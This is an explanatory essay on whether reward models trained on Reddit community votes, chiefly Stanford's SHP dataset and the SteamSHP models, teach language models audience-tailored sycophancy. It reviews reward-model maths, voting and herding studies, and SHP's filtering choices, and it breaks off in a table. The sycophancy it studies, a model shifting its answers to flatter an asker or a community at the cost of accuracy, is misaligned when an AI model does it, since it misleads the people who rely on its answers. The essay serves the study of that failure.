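# Whether reward models trained on community votes learn to echo their audience

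## Reward models trained on votes, and what audience-tailored sycophancy would be

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that answer. AI developers use reward models to train the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

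Developers usually teach a reward model what people prefer by paying annotators to compare answers. Forums such as Reddit are a cheaper source of preferences because their readers have already voted on a vast number of answers, unpaid and for their own reasons. But those readers belong to communities with shared beliefs, which may affect how they vote. A reward model trained on their votes could learn what makes an answer useful, but it could also learn that answers do well on a given forum when they repeat what its members already think. A language model trained on that reward model's scores could then repeat each audience's opinions back to it.

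### From preference pairs to a trained language model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same question and a label for the one that people preferred. The label is relative, so a pair can be useful for training even if both answers are wrong, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

To get from pairs to numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is written as e^r, with r the reward, the formula becomes

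P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the question and any text around it, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88 percent chance.

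Developers build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. They then train it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response two points below.

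The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a question changes nothing. For the same reason, learning that one forum votes more freely than another doesn't improve a reward model's predictions, but learning which answers get more votes on a given forum can. Because the reward also depends on x, the same answer can receive a different score when a forum's name appears beside the question. The formula therefore allows scoring by audience, but whether a given reward model does this depends on the data and on how much x reveals about the audience.

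The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward the answers that scored well. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want and the policy can over-optimize it. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. When β is small, a slight preference in the reward can make the answers nearly uniform. For example, suppose a policy has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and one has a reward one point higher. The ideal policy gives that answer 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and 98 percent of the time when β is 0.25.

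A cruder way to use the same scores is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Developers can also train the policy on these highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions drew 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate example answers, usually before any training on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

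### Votes in place of hired raters

The best-known public dataset of this sort is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built from Reddit. It holds about 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) is labeled as preferred. A timing rule prevents a comment from winning just because it was posted earlier.

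A commissioned rating is one person's judgment, made under instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two machine-written responses as if they had written the request themselves. A Reddit score is the sum of votes from many people, who react without instructions to text other people wrote and can see the running total.

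The two sources also differ in who judges. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who labels the answers should be the one who wrote the prompt, since separating the roles might avoid sycophancy. On a forum the roles are already mostly separate, because the asker has at most one vote on each answer and the audience, the readers who vote, decides the rest. This shifts most of the power from the one person with a personal stake in agreement to a crowd that may share a worldview.

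### Flattering the asker and flattering the room

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Later researchers have tried to specify what counts as unwanted. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when doing so conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it as inappropriate agreement and explicitly exclude endorsement of valid claims.

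All of these concern sycophancy toward the user. Asker-directed sycophancy means favoring an answer, without justification, because it agrees with or flatters the person asking. Training on votes could also produce audience-tailored sycophancy, which means favoring an answer because it matches what the implied audience believes, so that the favored answer changes when the audience does.

Suppose someone posts the same question, word for word, to a conservative forum and a progressive one: "Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs in my town?" On each forum, one answer says yes, employers will cut staff, and another says no, that fear is a myth. A careful answer would say that it depends on the size of the increase and on what local employers already pay. The asker has given no opinion to flatter, but a reward model with the audience-tailored habit would still score "yes" higher on the conservative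 forum and "no" higher on the progressive one.

The table shows which answer each habit would favor when the asker takes a side. It also includes a third pattern, a fixed bias toward "no", which is easy to mistake for the other two.

| Asker and forum | Asker-directed | Audience-tailored | Fixed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of the rise, conservative forum | yes | yes | no |
| Opponent of the rise, progressive forum | yes | no | no |
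| Supporter of the rise, conservative forum | no | yes | no |
| Supporter of the rise, progressive forum | no | no | no |

When askers agree with their forum, an answer that flatters one also flatters the other, so only askers who disagree with their forum can reveal which of the two a reward model flatters. Testing only on the progressive forum also can't distinguish tailoring from a fixed bias, because both would rank "no" first every time. To distinguish them, a test has to keep the question and both answers the same, change the audience, and check whether the gap between the two rewards moves toward the new audience's beliefs.

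A reward model trained on Reddit data could learn a fixed bias. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, according to Stanford's notes on SHP, and the model could absorb their outlook and apply it to everyone. This would be a different fault from audience-tailored sycophancy and would call for different remedies.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published concept to audience-tailoring. They call it perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint. For example, a model might describe a news article from a conservative angle for a conservative reader without endorsing the reader's politics. They distinguish this from agreement sycophancy, which is flattery and over-agreement. However, they study mirroring of individual users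 rather than crowds.

Much adjustment to an audience is harmless or good. Readers want equations on a physics forum, an analogy on a forum for beginners, and citations on askhistorians, a heavily moderated history forum in SHP. A reward model that tracks such differences has learned something useful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for sycophancy, with three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue to a belief or preference, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding, proper caveats or the correction of a false premise. The paper explicitly says that politeness, a friendly tone or a change of style does not count as such a shift. The test is about users, but it also applies to audiences if a cue to the community replaces the cue from the user.

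OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, makes nearly the same distinction. Under the spec, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not change with how the user phrases it, but the assistant may acknowledge or empathize with the user's view. One reply it marks as a violation is "I like whichever president you like!"

Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from a good answer when a community's values are part of the question. Someone who asks a vegan forum for a dinner recipe wants one without meat, and a good answer respects that. But if they ask whether vegans need a source of vitamin B12, they should get the answer a dietitian would give, however the members feel about supplements. Most cases are less clear. Jain and colleagues concede that the point at which mirroring becomes excessive is a normative judgment, and Bhattacharjee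 and colleagues put value-based claims in their own category rather than forcing them into true or false. A community can also be right. Physicists who upvote a correct answer are agreeing with it too, but a reward model that learns from their votes to prefer correct physics isn't learning sycophancy.

Sycophancy also has to be distinguished from plain error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this by counting only cases in which the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, so lack of knowledge cannot explain why it then repeats a user's false claim. For a reward model, the natural counterpart to that neutral answer is its ranking of the same two answers when the prompt contains no hint of a community.

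### What has to be true for the worry to be right

No published experiment appears to use SHP to trace the effect all the way from Reddit's votes to a language model's answers. The worry is justified only if four things are true, which the following sections cover in this order.

1. **Votes reward agreement with the community.** Members have to upvote an answer partly because it fits their beliefs, over and above its being clear, funny or correct.
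2. **The dataset keeps that signal.** Its makers choose which forums, posts and comments to include, and their choices could dilute the effect or concentrate it.
3. **The reward model can tell which audience is meant, and uses it.** It needs a community cue, anything in the input that reveals the community, from a subreddit's name to the vocabulary of the post. It also has to rank answers differently because of that cue.
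4. **Training carries the habit into the policy.** The answers that people eventually read have to change with the audience, and not just the scores behind them.

Even if a step toward tailoring fails, the votes can still affect the reward model. In the minimum wage example, "no" might win 80 percent of the comparisons on the progressive forum and 20 percent on the conservative one. A reward model that recognizes the forum can tailor its scores, putting "no" 1.39 points ahead on the first and 1.39 points behind on the second. A model that can't recognize the forum must fit the pooled votes with a single gap. That gap is zero if both forums supply equally many pairs. If the progressive forum supplies three quarters of them, "no" wins 65 percent of the pooled comparisons, and the model learns a fixed bias that puts "no" 0.62 points ahead for everyone.

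Whether an assistant echoes a user's politics does seem to depend on whether it recognizes them. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then had them rate political explanations that models wrote with and without that history. Participants rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 percent. The explanations moved toward a participant's views only where the model had inferred those views correctly, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The study tested finished assistants responding to individuals, in a small sample of US college students, so it is an analogy for recognition in a reward model and not a direct test of it.

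Shapira and colleagues distinguish learning a reward from comparisons from optimizing a policy against that reward. In their analysis, optimization can amplify a bias but does not create one, so any tailoring it strengthens must already be in the reward. Whatever the reward model learned about communities can affect a chatbot's answer only if something in the conversation suggests a community, and users rarely name a subreddit.

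## How far community votes reward agreement with the community

Members' accounts of how people vote on Reddit suggest that comments lose points for their opinions more often than they would if everyone followed the site's voting convention. Reddit discourages its members from downvoting anything that isn't spam, off-topic or otherwise improper, as Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*.

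### Downvotes for dissent

Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, interviewed 20 Reddit users who post about gun policy, half of them in favor of stricter regulation and half against. Ten participants named the downvote as an obstacle to talking with people who disagree. They said members downvote comments that conflict with a forum's norms. Each downvote lowers the writer's karma, a running total that affects their standing elsewhere on Reddit. Reddit also collapses a comment once its score falls to about −5, so fewer readers see it. Seven participants said their posts had been well received in forums where members shared their stance.

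One participant wanted separate ways to agree or disagree with an opinion and to report off-topic or unproductive comments. Reddit users do both with the same vote, so a reward model trained on scores cannot directly distinguish a bad comment from one that voters disagree with.

Scores can also understate a community's hostility to dissent. Participants said that fear of downvotes made them hesitate to post views that clash with a group's norms, and comments that are never posted can't appear in the comparisons used to train a reward model. Some votes come from outside the community. One participant posted in favor of gun control on a forum that mostly shares that view, but the post still drew mass downvotes. The participant blamed brigading, in which outsiders come to a forum to downvote its posts. If that explanation is right, a reward model trained on that thread would learn the outsiders'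 preferences as if they were the forum's.

People who lose votes may blame their opinions when the real problem was their tone, so it helps to look at the scores themselves. In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) studied scores from July 2016 to December 2019 in two right-wing subreddits (r/The_Donald and r/Conservative) and two left-wing ones (r/SandersForPresident and r/ChapoTrapHouse). Efstratiou identified members of each who had also taken part in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, and matched each with a similar member of the same subreddit who had not. The matching used seven measures, including number of comments and date of first comment. As a check, Efstratiou compared the news sources the two groups linked to and found that those shared by r/changemyview participants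 were less one-sided.

The table shows the average score per comment in each home subreddit.

| Home subreddit | r/changemyview participants | Matched members | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | 17.5% |
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | 13.3% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 12.25 | 13.29 | 7.8% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.5% |

The participants scored lower in all four communities, although the gap on r/Conservative is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even the larger gaps are small compared with the normal variation between users, at most about 0.15 standard deviations. Much of the difference arises because the matched members wrote the highest-scoring comments.

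These results are only indirect evidence about dissent, because Efstratiou compared people and did not check whether their comments disagreed with the forum. The r/changemyview participants also wrote more complex and less confident prose and were generally less hostile, any of which might have cost them votes. But the results could understate the penalty, because Efstratiou counted people as members of a subreddit only if their overall score there was above 1, which left out anyone the community had rejected outright.

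*Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) sorts users by their average comment score within each subreddit, and the same user can be in the top third on one and the bottom third on another. For example, a Clinton supporter might score high on r/hillaryclinton and low on r/politics, which has a more mixed membership. Comparing the same user's scores across subreddits doesn't control for what they write, since people may argue differently among friends than among opponents.

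Even on forums devoted to facts, voters may favor answers they agree with. Efstratiou cites interviews with moderators of r/AskHistorians, one of the forums in SHP. The moderators said that visitors mostly upvote comments that look attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes, though this is the moderators' impression rather than a measurement.

### How early votes change later ones

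Because Reddit's voters can see a running total, they may copy the votes of earlier readers, which researchers call herding.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or neither. According to MIT News, the artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised the final rating by 25 percent on average. The artificial downvote led to more downvotes, but also to upvotes from readers correcting it, and the two effects canceled out.

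The random assignment was essential because a comment with a high rating may simply be good, in which case later readers would have upvoted it anyway (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The researchers also checked whether the artificial votes had just changed who voted. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

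Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Four days after each artificial vote, they recorded the final score and subtracted their own vote from it. The results differ from those of the 2013 experiment:

| Setting | One artificial upvote | One artificial downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed news site, comments | +25% | no lasting effect |
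| Reddit, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit, comments | no significant effect on the average | −37% |

The likely reason is how each site displays comments. The unnamed site listed them by time, whereas Reddit ranks them by votes and by default shows only the top 200. One early downvote can therefore push a new comment out of sight before anyone can counter it with an upvote. Most comments in the Reddit experiment received no votes, so a single vote could make a large difference.

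The artificial votes were random, so herding by itself favors no particular opinion. It raises some comments' scores by luck, which doesn't train a reward model to tailor its scores to a community's beliefs. On a real forum, however, the first voters are often members. If they lean even slightly against dissent, Reddit's ranking can turn a few early downvotes into a large difference in the final scores. A reward model trained on those scores could then learn a stronger preference for agreement than most members hold.

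Scores can also differ from what people prefer when nobody is influencing them. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) describes GuessTheKarma, an internet game in which players chose between images in 400 pairs without seeing the images' votes or ranking. Reddit scores predicted the players' choices poorly.

### What else votes reward

Votes also depend on qualities that have little to do with belief. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) analyzed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's record, the time of posting and the community. They estimate that each standard deviation increase in clarity raises the odds of a high score by about 40 percent. Posts that open a broad discussion have about 43 percent higher odds than narrow requests for help, and toxic language lowers the odds by about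 5 percent. These figures are for posts, so they may not apply to the comments that make up SHP's preference pairs.

They also found that hedged language lowers scores. In the minimum wage example, this would lower the score of the careful answer, "it depends", on both forums. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to prefer confident answers everywhere, which would be a fixed bias rather than tailoring to each audience.

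Members also seem to like comments that sound like their own. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, built statistical models of the style of eight subreddits, based on each one's common words and grammatical patterns, and measured how closely discussion threads matched that style. In all eight, threads that matched better tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.53 on r/politics, 0.32 on r/askscience, 0.14 on r/atheism and 0.13 on r/fitness, where 1 would mean that ranking threads by style match and by score gave the same order. Threads that better matched a subreddit's usual topics did not show the same tendency.

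Style is a poor stand-in for belief. The members of r/atheism share a belief by definition, yet the correlation there was among the weakest. Matching other people's style doesn't always go with higher scores, either. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) reports that people in a conversation match each other's style less in low-scoring comments than in higher-scoring ones, but that the trend reverses among comments with very high scores.

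Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites best known for its programming forum, is a useful comparison. Members vote on answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. The network removes posts that are overly subjective or argumentative, so voters have fewer dissenting posts to vote down, but their votes still reflect more than correctness.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, studied votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters favored answers that appeared near the top of the page, took up more of the total text, or had been accepted by the asker. They were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before, although the text was the same. Voters relied more on all of these shortcuts when a question had many answers. An experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) isolated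 the effect of position by having paid workers pick the best answer to real questions from a Stack Exchange forum for English learners. Even a slight change in an answer's position could raise its chance of being picked by up to 30 percent, compared with a random order.

Researchers disagree about how much an answerer's reputation affects votes. Burghardt and colleagues found little effect, while Dev and colleagues found a substantial one. This may partly be because they measured reputation differently. Burghardt and colleagues used the reputation score, whereas Dev and colleagues also looked at gold, silver and bronze badges and found that these influenced voters more than the score did.

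A reward model receives only text, so it can't learn to score answers higher for their position on the page or their author's badges unless the text reveals them. The effects of position and badges on votes mostly add noise to the labels. Length is visible in the text, so a model could learn to reward it directly. None of these influences on votes would make the model's scores change with the audience's beliefs.

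Some communities set out to reward dissent. The subreddit r/unpopularopinion, for example, invites opinions that people would hesitate to voice elsewhere. Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019), in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, observed it for three months and interviewed seven regular users and three moderators, including the founder. They found that the opinions that reached the front page were mostly those of the forum's majority, which they describe as young white men, and that minority views were neglected. One user said he usually upvotes opinions he agrees with or likes.

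One moderator explained that an opinion can be unpopular in society but popular on the forum, so members can vote for what looks to them like brave dissent while agreeing with it completely. Moderators try to help by removing opinions they consider popular, but one participant objected that the outcome then depends on the moderators' beliefs instead. The study is small and based on volunteers, but it suggests that changing the voting rule isn't enough to stop people from voting for opinions they already hold.

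### Separating agreement from quality

If researchers labeled every comment on a forum by whether it agreed with the majority, and found that the agreeing comments scored higher, they would not have shown that agreement raised the scores.

On a hypothetical forum, voters care only about sources and give every sourced comment 10 points and every unsourced one 4. Regular members know the literature and share the majority view, so 70 percent of comments that agree with the majority cite sources, compared with 30 percent of dissenting ones. Agreeing comments therefore average 8.2 points, about 41 percent more than the 5.8 for dissenting ones, even though no voter rewarded agreement.

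Other differences could produce a similar gap. Members who agree with the community may comment earlier, when more readers are still to come, or have better reputations. Past votes may also have shaped the community's beliefs before researchers measure them, because people who read highly upvoted comments may adopt the opinions in them.

Comments in the same thread answer the same post and draw much the same readers, so comparing them removes some of these problems. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, uses this approach to study which kinds of language get higher scores. The approach can't rule out other differences between the comments as an explanation. The researchers also tested whether an unmeasured factor, such as how directly a comment answers the question, might explain which comments the search tool selects. Their main findings held, but several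 smaller ones did not.

Dev and colleagues compared ordinary regression with instrumental variables, a method that uses something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. For reputation, one candidate was the number of views on questions that a person had answered before. Popular questions bring their answerers more votes and therefore more badges, but they shouldn't make the person's next answer any better. The comparison showed how far a plain correlation can mislead, since ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A similar variable for agreement would be hard to find, because whatever changes a comment's stance usually changes its wording and author too.

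Researchers could get clearer evidence from an experiment in which they write pairs of answers that take opposite sides but match in length, tone and sourcing, then show both to members of two forums with opposing beliefs. Suppose one pair answers "yes" and "no" to a question about the minimum wage. If "no" wins because it is the better answer, it should win about as often on both forums. If it wins 40 percent of comparisons on the conservative forum and 70 percent on the progressive one, the 30-point difference has to come from the audience. Including questions with a settled answer would improve the experiment, because a legitimate difference in values can't explain a shift away from that answer.

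Posting such answers on live forums would deceive the members, and herding would distort the results. Researchers could avoid both problems by recruiting members to judge the pairs in private, with the order randomized and scores hidden. A second group could judge the same pairs with early votes shown, which would reveal how much herding adds to the members' own preferences. None of the studies above included this test. Together they make it likely that agreement earns votes on some forums, but they don't show how many.

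### Where the signal should be strong or weak

Agreement should matter most on political forums and on forums built around a shared identity, where members already have a position on much of what people ask. The gun interviews and the 2013 experiment both fit this expectation. MIT News reports that herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not IT, economics, general news or "fun". The researchers didn't establish why, and economics is often ideological too, so a forum's topic is only a rough guide to how much agreement matters.

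Votes should reward agreement less on technical forums. Someone who asks why a program crashes can try the suggested fix, and matching the members' opinions does little to help an answer that fails. Loyalties can still affect votes when the question is which programming language or tool to use. Factual forums on subjects that people feel strongly about, such as history or nutrition, probably fall in between.

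How similarly a forum's members write is a poor guide to how much its votes reward agreement. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, found that people adapt their language more in niche communities with strict moderation. To check their model, they included r/changemyview among the subreddits where they expected the most conformity, even though its members come to argue. Strict rules can make people write alike even when they disagree. Most of the subreddits in SHP are places to ask questions, not partisan forums, so their votes probably reward agreement less than votes on the gun forums do.

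## How Stanford SHP turns votes into training comparisons

Stanford SHP keeps 385,563 pairs of direct replies to posts on 18 subreddits and discards a great deal. If Reddit's voters favor agreement, a reward model trained on the dataset can learn that preference only from these pairs.

### The timing rule

Early comments tend to collect more votes whatever their merits, because more readers see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment scored higher, and labels that comment as preferred. It leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because exposure alone could explain the lead.

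The example on the dataset's card, which DagsHub reproduces, comes from the cooking forum r/askculinary. Someone has a weekend to break about 10 pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds. One commenter suggests soaking them in Pectinex, an enzyme product that cooks use on citrus. Another explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks, which doesn't answer the question. The Pectinex comment becomes the preferred answer because it scored higher, 340 to 166, and was posted two seconds later. The score ratio is about 2.05.

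A two-second gap gave neither comment a real head start, but the gap can be much longer. In an example from *SHP-2*, a larger successor to the dataset, the preferred answer was posted more than six hours after the other and won by 5 to 2.

Stanford's dataset card gives two contradictory versions of the timing rule. In the opening explanation, the preferred comment A must be the later one. In the numbered selection criteria, A must be written "no later than" B, which is backwards. The raspberry pair fits only the opening explanation. The data fields also match that explanation, since one records how many seconds after the losing comment the winner appeared, and its value is never negative. Anyone who rebuilt SHP from the numbered criteria would keep the pairs its makers meant to discard.

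Even when applied correctly, the rule can change how often comments that agree with the majority win in the training data. Suppose a forum produces 200 pairs, each with one comment that agrees with the majority and one that dissents. The agreeing comment wins 80 percent of the time when it is posted first and 40 percent when it is posted second. The table shows which pairs the rule keeps.

| Agreeing comment came first in | Agreement's share of wins, all 200 pairs | Pairs kept | Agreement's share of wins, kept pairs |
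|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 pairs | 60% | 60 | 67% |
| 150 of 200 pairs | 70% | 50 | 40% |

In the first row, the rule exaggerates the voters' taste for agreement, because agreeing comments win despite being posted later more often than dissenting ones do. In the second row, agreeing members tend to comment first, so the rule discards most of their wins. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to score dissenting comments higher, even though the voters prefer agreement. It remains unclear which row is closer to Reddit. Researchers would need the complete threads to find out, because SHP leaves out every pair in which the earlier comment won.

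### What the other filters remove

SHP includes a pair of comments only if both have a score of at least 2, which means each has more upvotes than downvotes. This filter removes the clearest evidence of conformity, because a comment that members downvote heavily for its opinion never appears in the dataset, even as the less preferred comment in a pair.

Dissenting comments with low positive scores can still appear in the comparisons. Suppose a thread has two comments that agree with the forum, scoring 40 and 12, and two that dissent, scoring 3 and −8. Of the four possible pairs of an agreeing and a dissenting comment, the filter removes the two that include the comment at −8. In the other two, the agreeing comment is marked as preferred, provided the pair also passes the timing rule. A reward model trained on such data can learn that dissent does less well than agreement, but the data contains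 no answers that the community rejected outright.

SHP only includes posts with a score of at least 10, so the forum must have received each question fairly well. Questions whose premise annoys members are less likely to qualify, and these often come from people who disagree with the forum. In the minimum wage example, only questions from such people could show whether a reward model favors replies that flatter the asker or the audience. SHP probably contains few of these questions outside r/changemyview, where direct replies have to challenge the asker's view.

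SHP's method of finding posts also favored popular ones. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the researchers started with those and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which yielded up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Very popular threads can attract readers from outside the forum, whose votes may reflect the outlook of Reddit as a whole. If so, a reward model trained on the data would learn less about each community's beliefs and more of a fixed bias toward Reddit's general outlook.

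Busy threads can also contribute many comparisons. SHP includes at most 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs before the other filters apply. One comment could win up to 49 of them, and Stanford warns that models easily overfit to comments that appear repeatedly. If a thread's most popular comment scored well because of the opinion it expressed, the dataset will contain many pairs that reward that opinion.

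Most of the remaining exclusions have less to do with opinion. SHP excludes edited posts, adult content, posts from 2023 or later, and comments by moderators, deleted accounts or the asker. It also excludes posts that only link to another page, which removes threads of reactions to a news story.

### How much of the data could carry opinion

SHP draws on subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value answers for being helpful. The selection criteria also favored forums where answers have some objective basis, such as r/askscience, over ones like r/AskAmericans, where answers rest on personal experience.

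The table sorts Stanford's counts by subject. The grouping is a rough judgment made here, not Stanford's own.

| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Humanities and social science | askphilosophy, askanthropology, askhistorians, asksocialscience | 22,555 | 5.8% |
| Law, workplace and university | askacademia, legaladvice, askhr | 67,871 | 17.6% |
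| Cooking and baking | askculinary, askbaking | 98,014 | 25.4% |
| Engineering and natural science | askengineers, askscience, askphysics | 86,440 | 22.4% |
| Fiction | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| General explanations | explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| Medicine, pets and cars | askdocs, askvet, askcarguys | 14,416 | 3.7% |

The first two rows, where opinion seems most likely to matter, make up about 17 percent of the pairs. Nearly half the dataset is about food, engineering or natural science.

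The 17 percent could be too high, because many pairs on r/askphilosophy probably compare two explanations of the same idea rather than two contested opinions. It could also be too low, because members of r/legaladvice may share attitudes toward landlords or the police, and members of r/askhr toward employers, and they could reward answers that fit those attitudes. A better estimate would require reading a sample of pairs and counting how many contain answers that take opposite sides.

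SHP's choice of subreddits limits how well a reward model can learn to tailor opinions to its audience, more than it limits a fixed bias. To learn that an opinion is popular with one audience but not another, the model needs comparisons on similar questions from communities that disagree. SHP has no pair of subreddits like the conservative and progressive forums in the minimum wage example. Where its subreddits cover the same topics, they mostly want different kinds of answers. If someone asked how a faster-than-light engine works, r/asksciencefiction would want an explanation that fits the story, while r/askphysics would want to know why nobody can build one. A reward model that learns this difference favors the kind of answer the asker wants.

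### What the labels reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities that win comparisons in SHP and six other preference datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data down into a small set of recurring features, to identify the main ways paired answers differ, and a language model to describe each feature in words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

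They highlight four features for SHP:

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Definitive, with no qualifications | +8 |
| Informal language or slang | +7 |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |

Hired raters and recruited participants often have different tastes from Reddit's voters. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, asserting a definite opinion lowered an answer's win rate by 8 points, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9. Annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM also disliked the jokes and informality that Reddit's voters like. Goyal and colleagues found that hedging lowers the scores of Reddit posts, and the voters' preference for unqualified answers extends that finding to comments.

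None of the four features is a position on an issue, but this is only weak evidence that SHP's labels don't reward conformity. The method finds features that recur across a dataset, so it could miss agreement with a forum, which may mean answering "yes" in one thread and "no" in the next. Movva and colleagues also analyzed SHP as a single dataset, so a preference peculiar to one small subreddit would be hard to see. The features also only correlate with winning, and voters may like something else that tends to come with them. A reward model can still learn a feature that didn't cause the votes.

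### SteamSHP, a reward model trained on these pairs

Stanford's natural language processing group trained two models on SHP and the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. *SteamSHP-XL*, which has 3 billion parameters, picks the preferred response in 72.8 percent of test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *SteamSHP-Large*, which has 780 million, gets 72.0 percent.

Each SteamSHP model takes as input the post, response A, response B and the question "Which response is better?", with no field for the subreddit. SHP records which subreddit each pair came from, so developers could add the name, but SteamSHP has to infer the community from the text.

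It can be easy to tell which forum a post came from. SHP's makers spelled out forum abbreviations, so "CMV" in a title became "Change my view that", which identifies r/changemyview almost as well as its name would. In other posts, the topic helps identify the forum, since a question about separating raspberries is unlikely to come from r/askphysics. But the models can handle only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. When an input is too long, Stanford NLP advises cutting the post and leaving the responses as intact as possible, which can remove clues to the community.

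The group used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples. From SHP, they kept pairs in which the winner scored at least twice as much as the loser, and took no more than five pairs from any post. They found that fewer comparisons with a stronger signal produced a better model. The raspberry pair just qualifies, as does a comment that beat another by 4 to 2, but one that won by 300 to 166 does not. The limit of five pairs stops a single long argument from dominating the training data. The ratio requirement may instead give more weight to communities that are united behind an opinion, since they could produce many lopsided results.

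SteamSHP compares two responses, but developers can also use it to score one. They put the response in slot A and a single period in slot B, then take the probability that the model outputs A as the score. The score is nearly always between 0.8 and 1. Ranking answers by these separate scores is only about half a percentage point less accurate than comparing them directly.

Two models trained on the same votes can still choose different responses. In the example on both model cards, someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5. One response suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". SteamSHP-XL chooses the freezing advice, and SteamSHP-Large chooses the marmalade.

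SteamSHP-XL is not consistently better or worse at predicting votes on the more opinionated forums:

| Subreddit | Accuracy of SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|
| legaladvice | 80.7% |
| askphysics | 80.0% |
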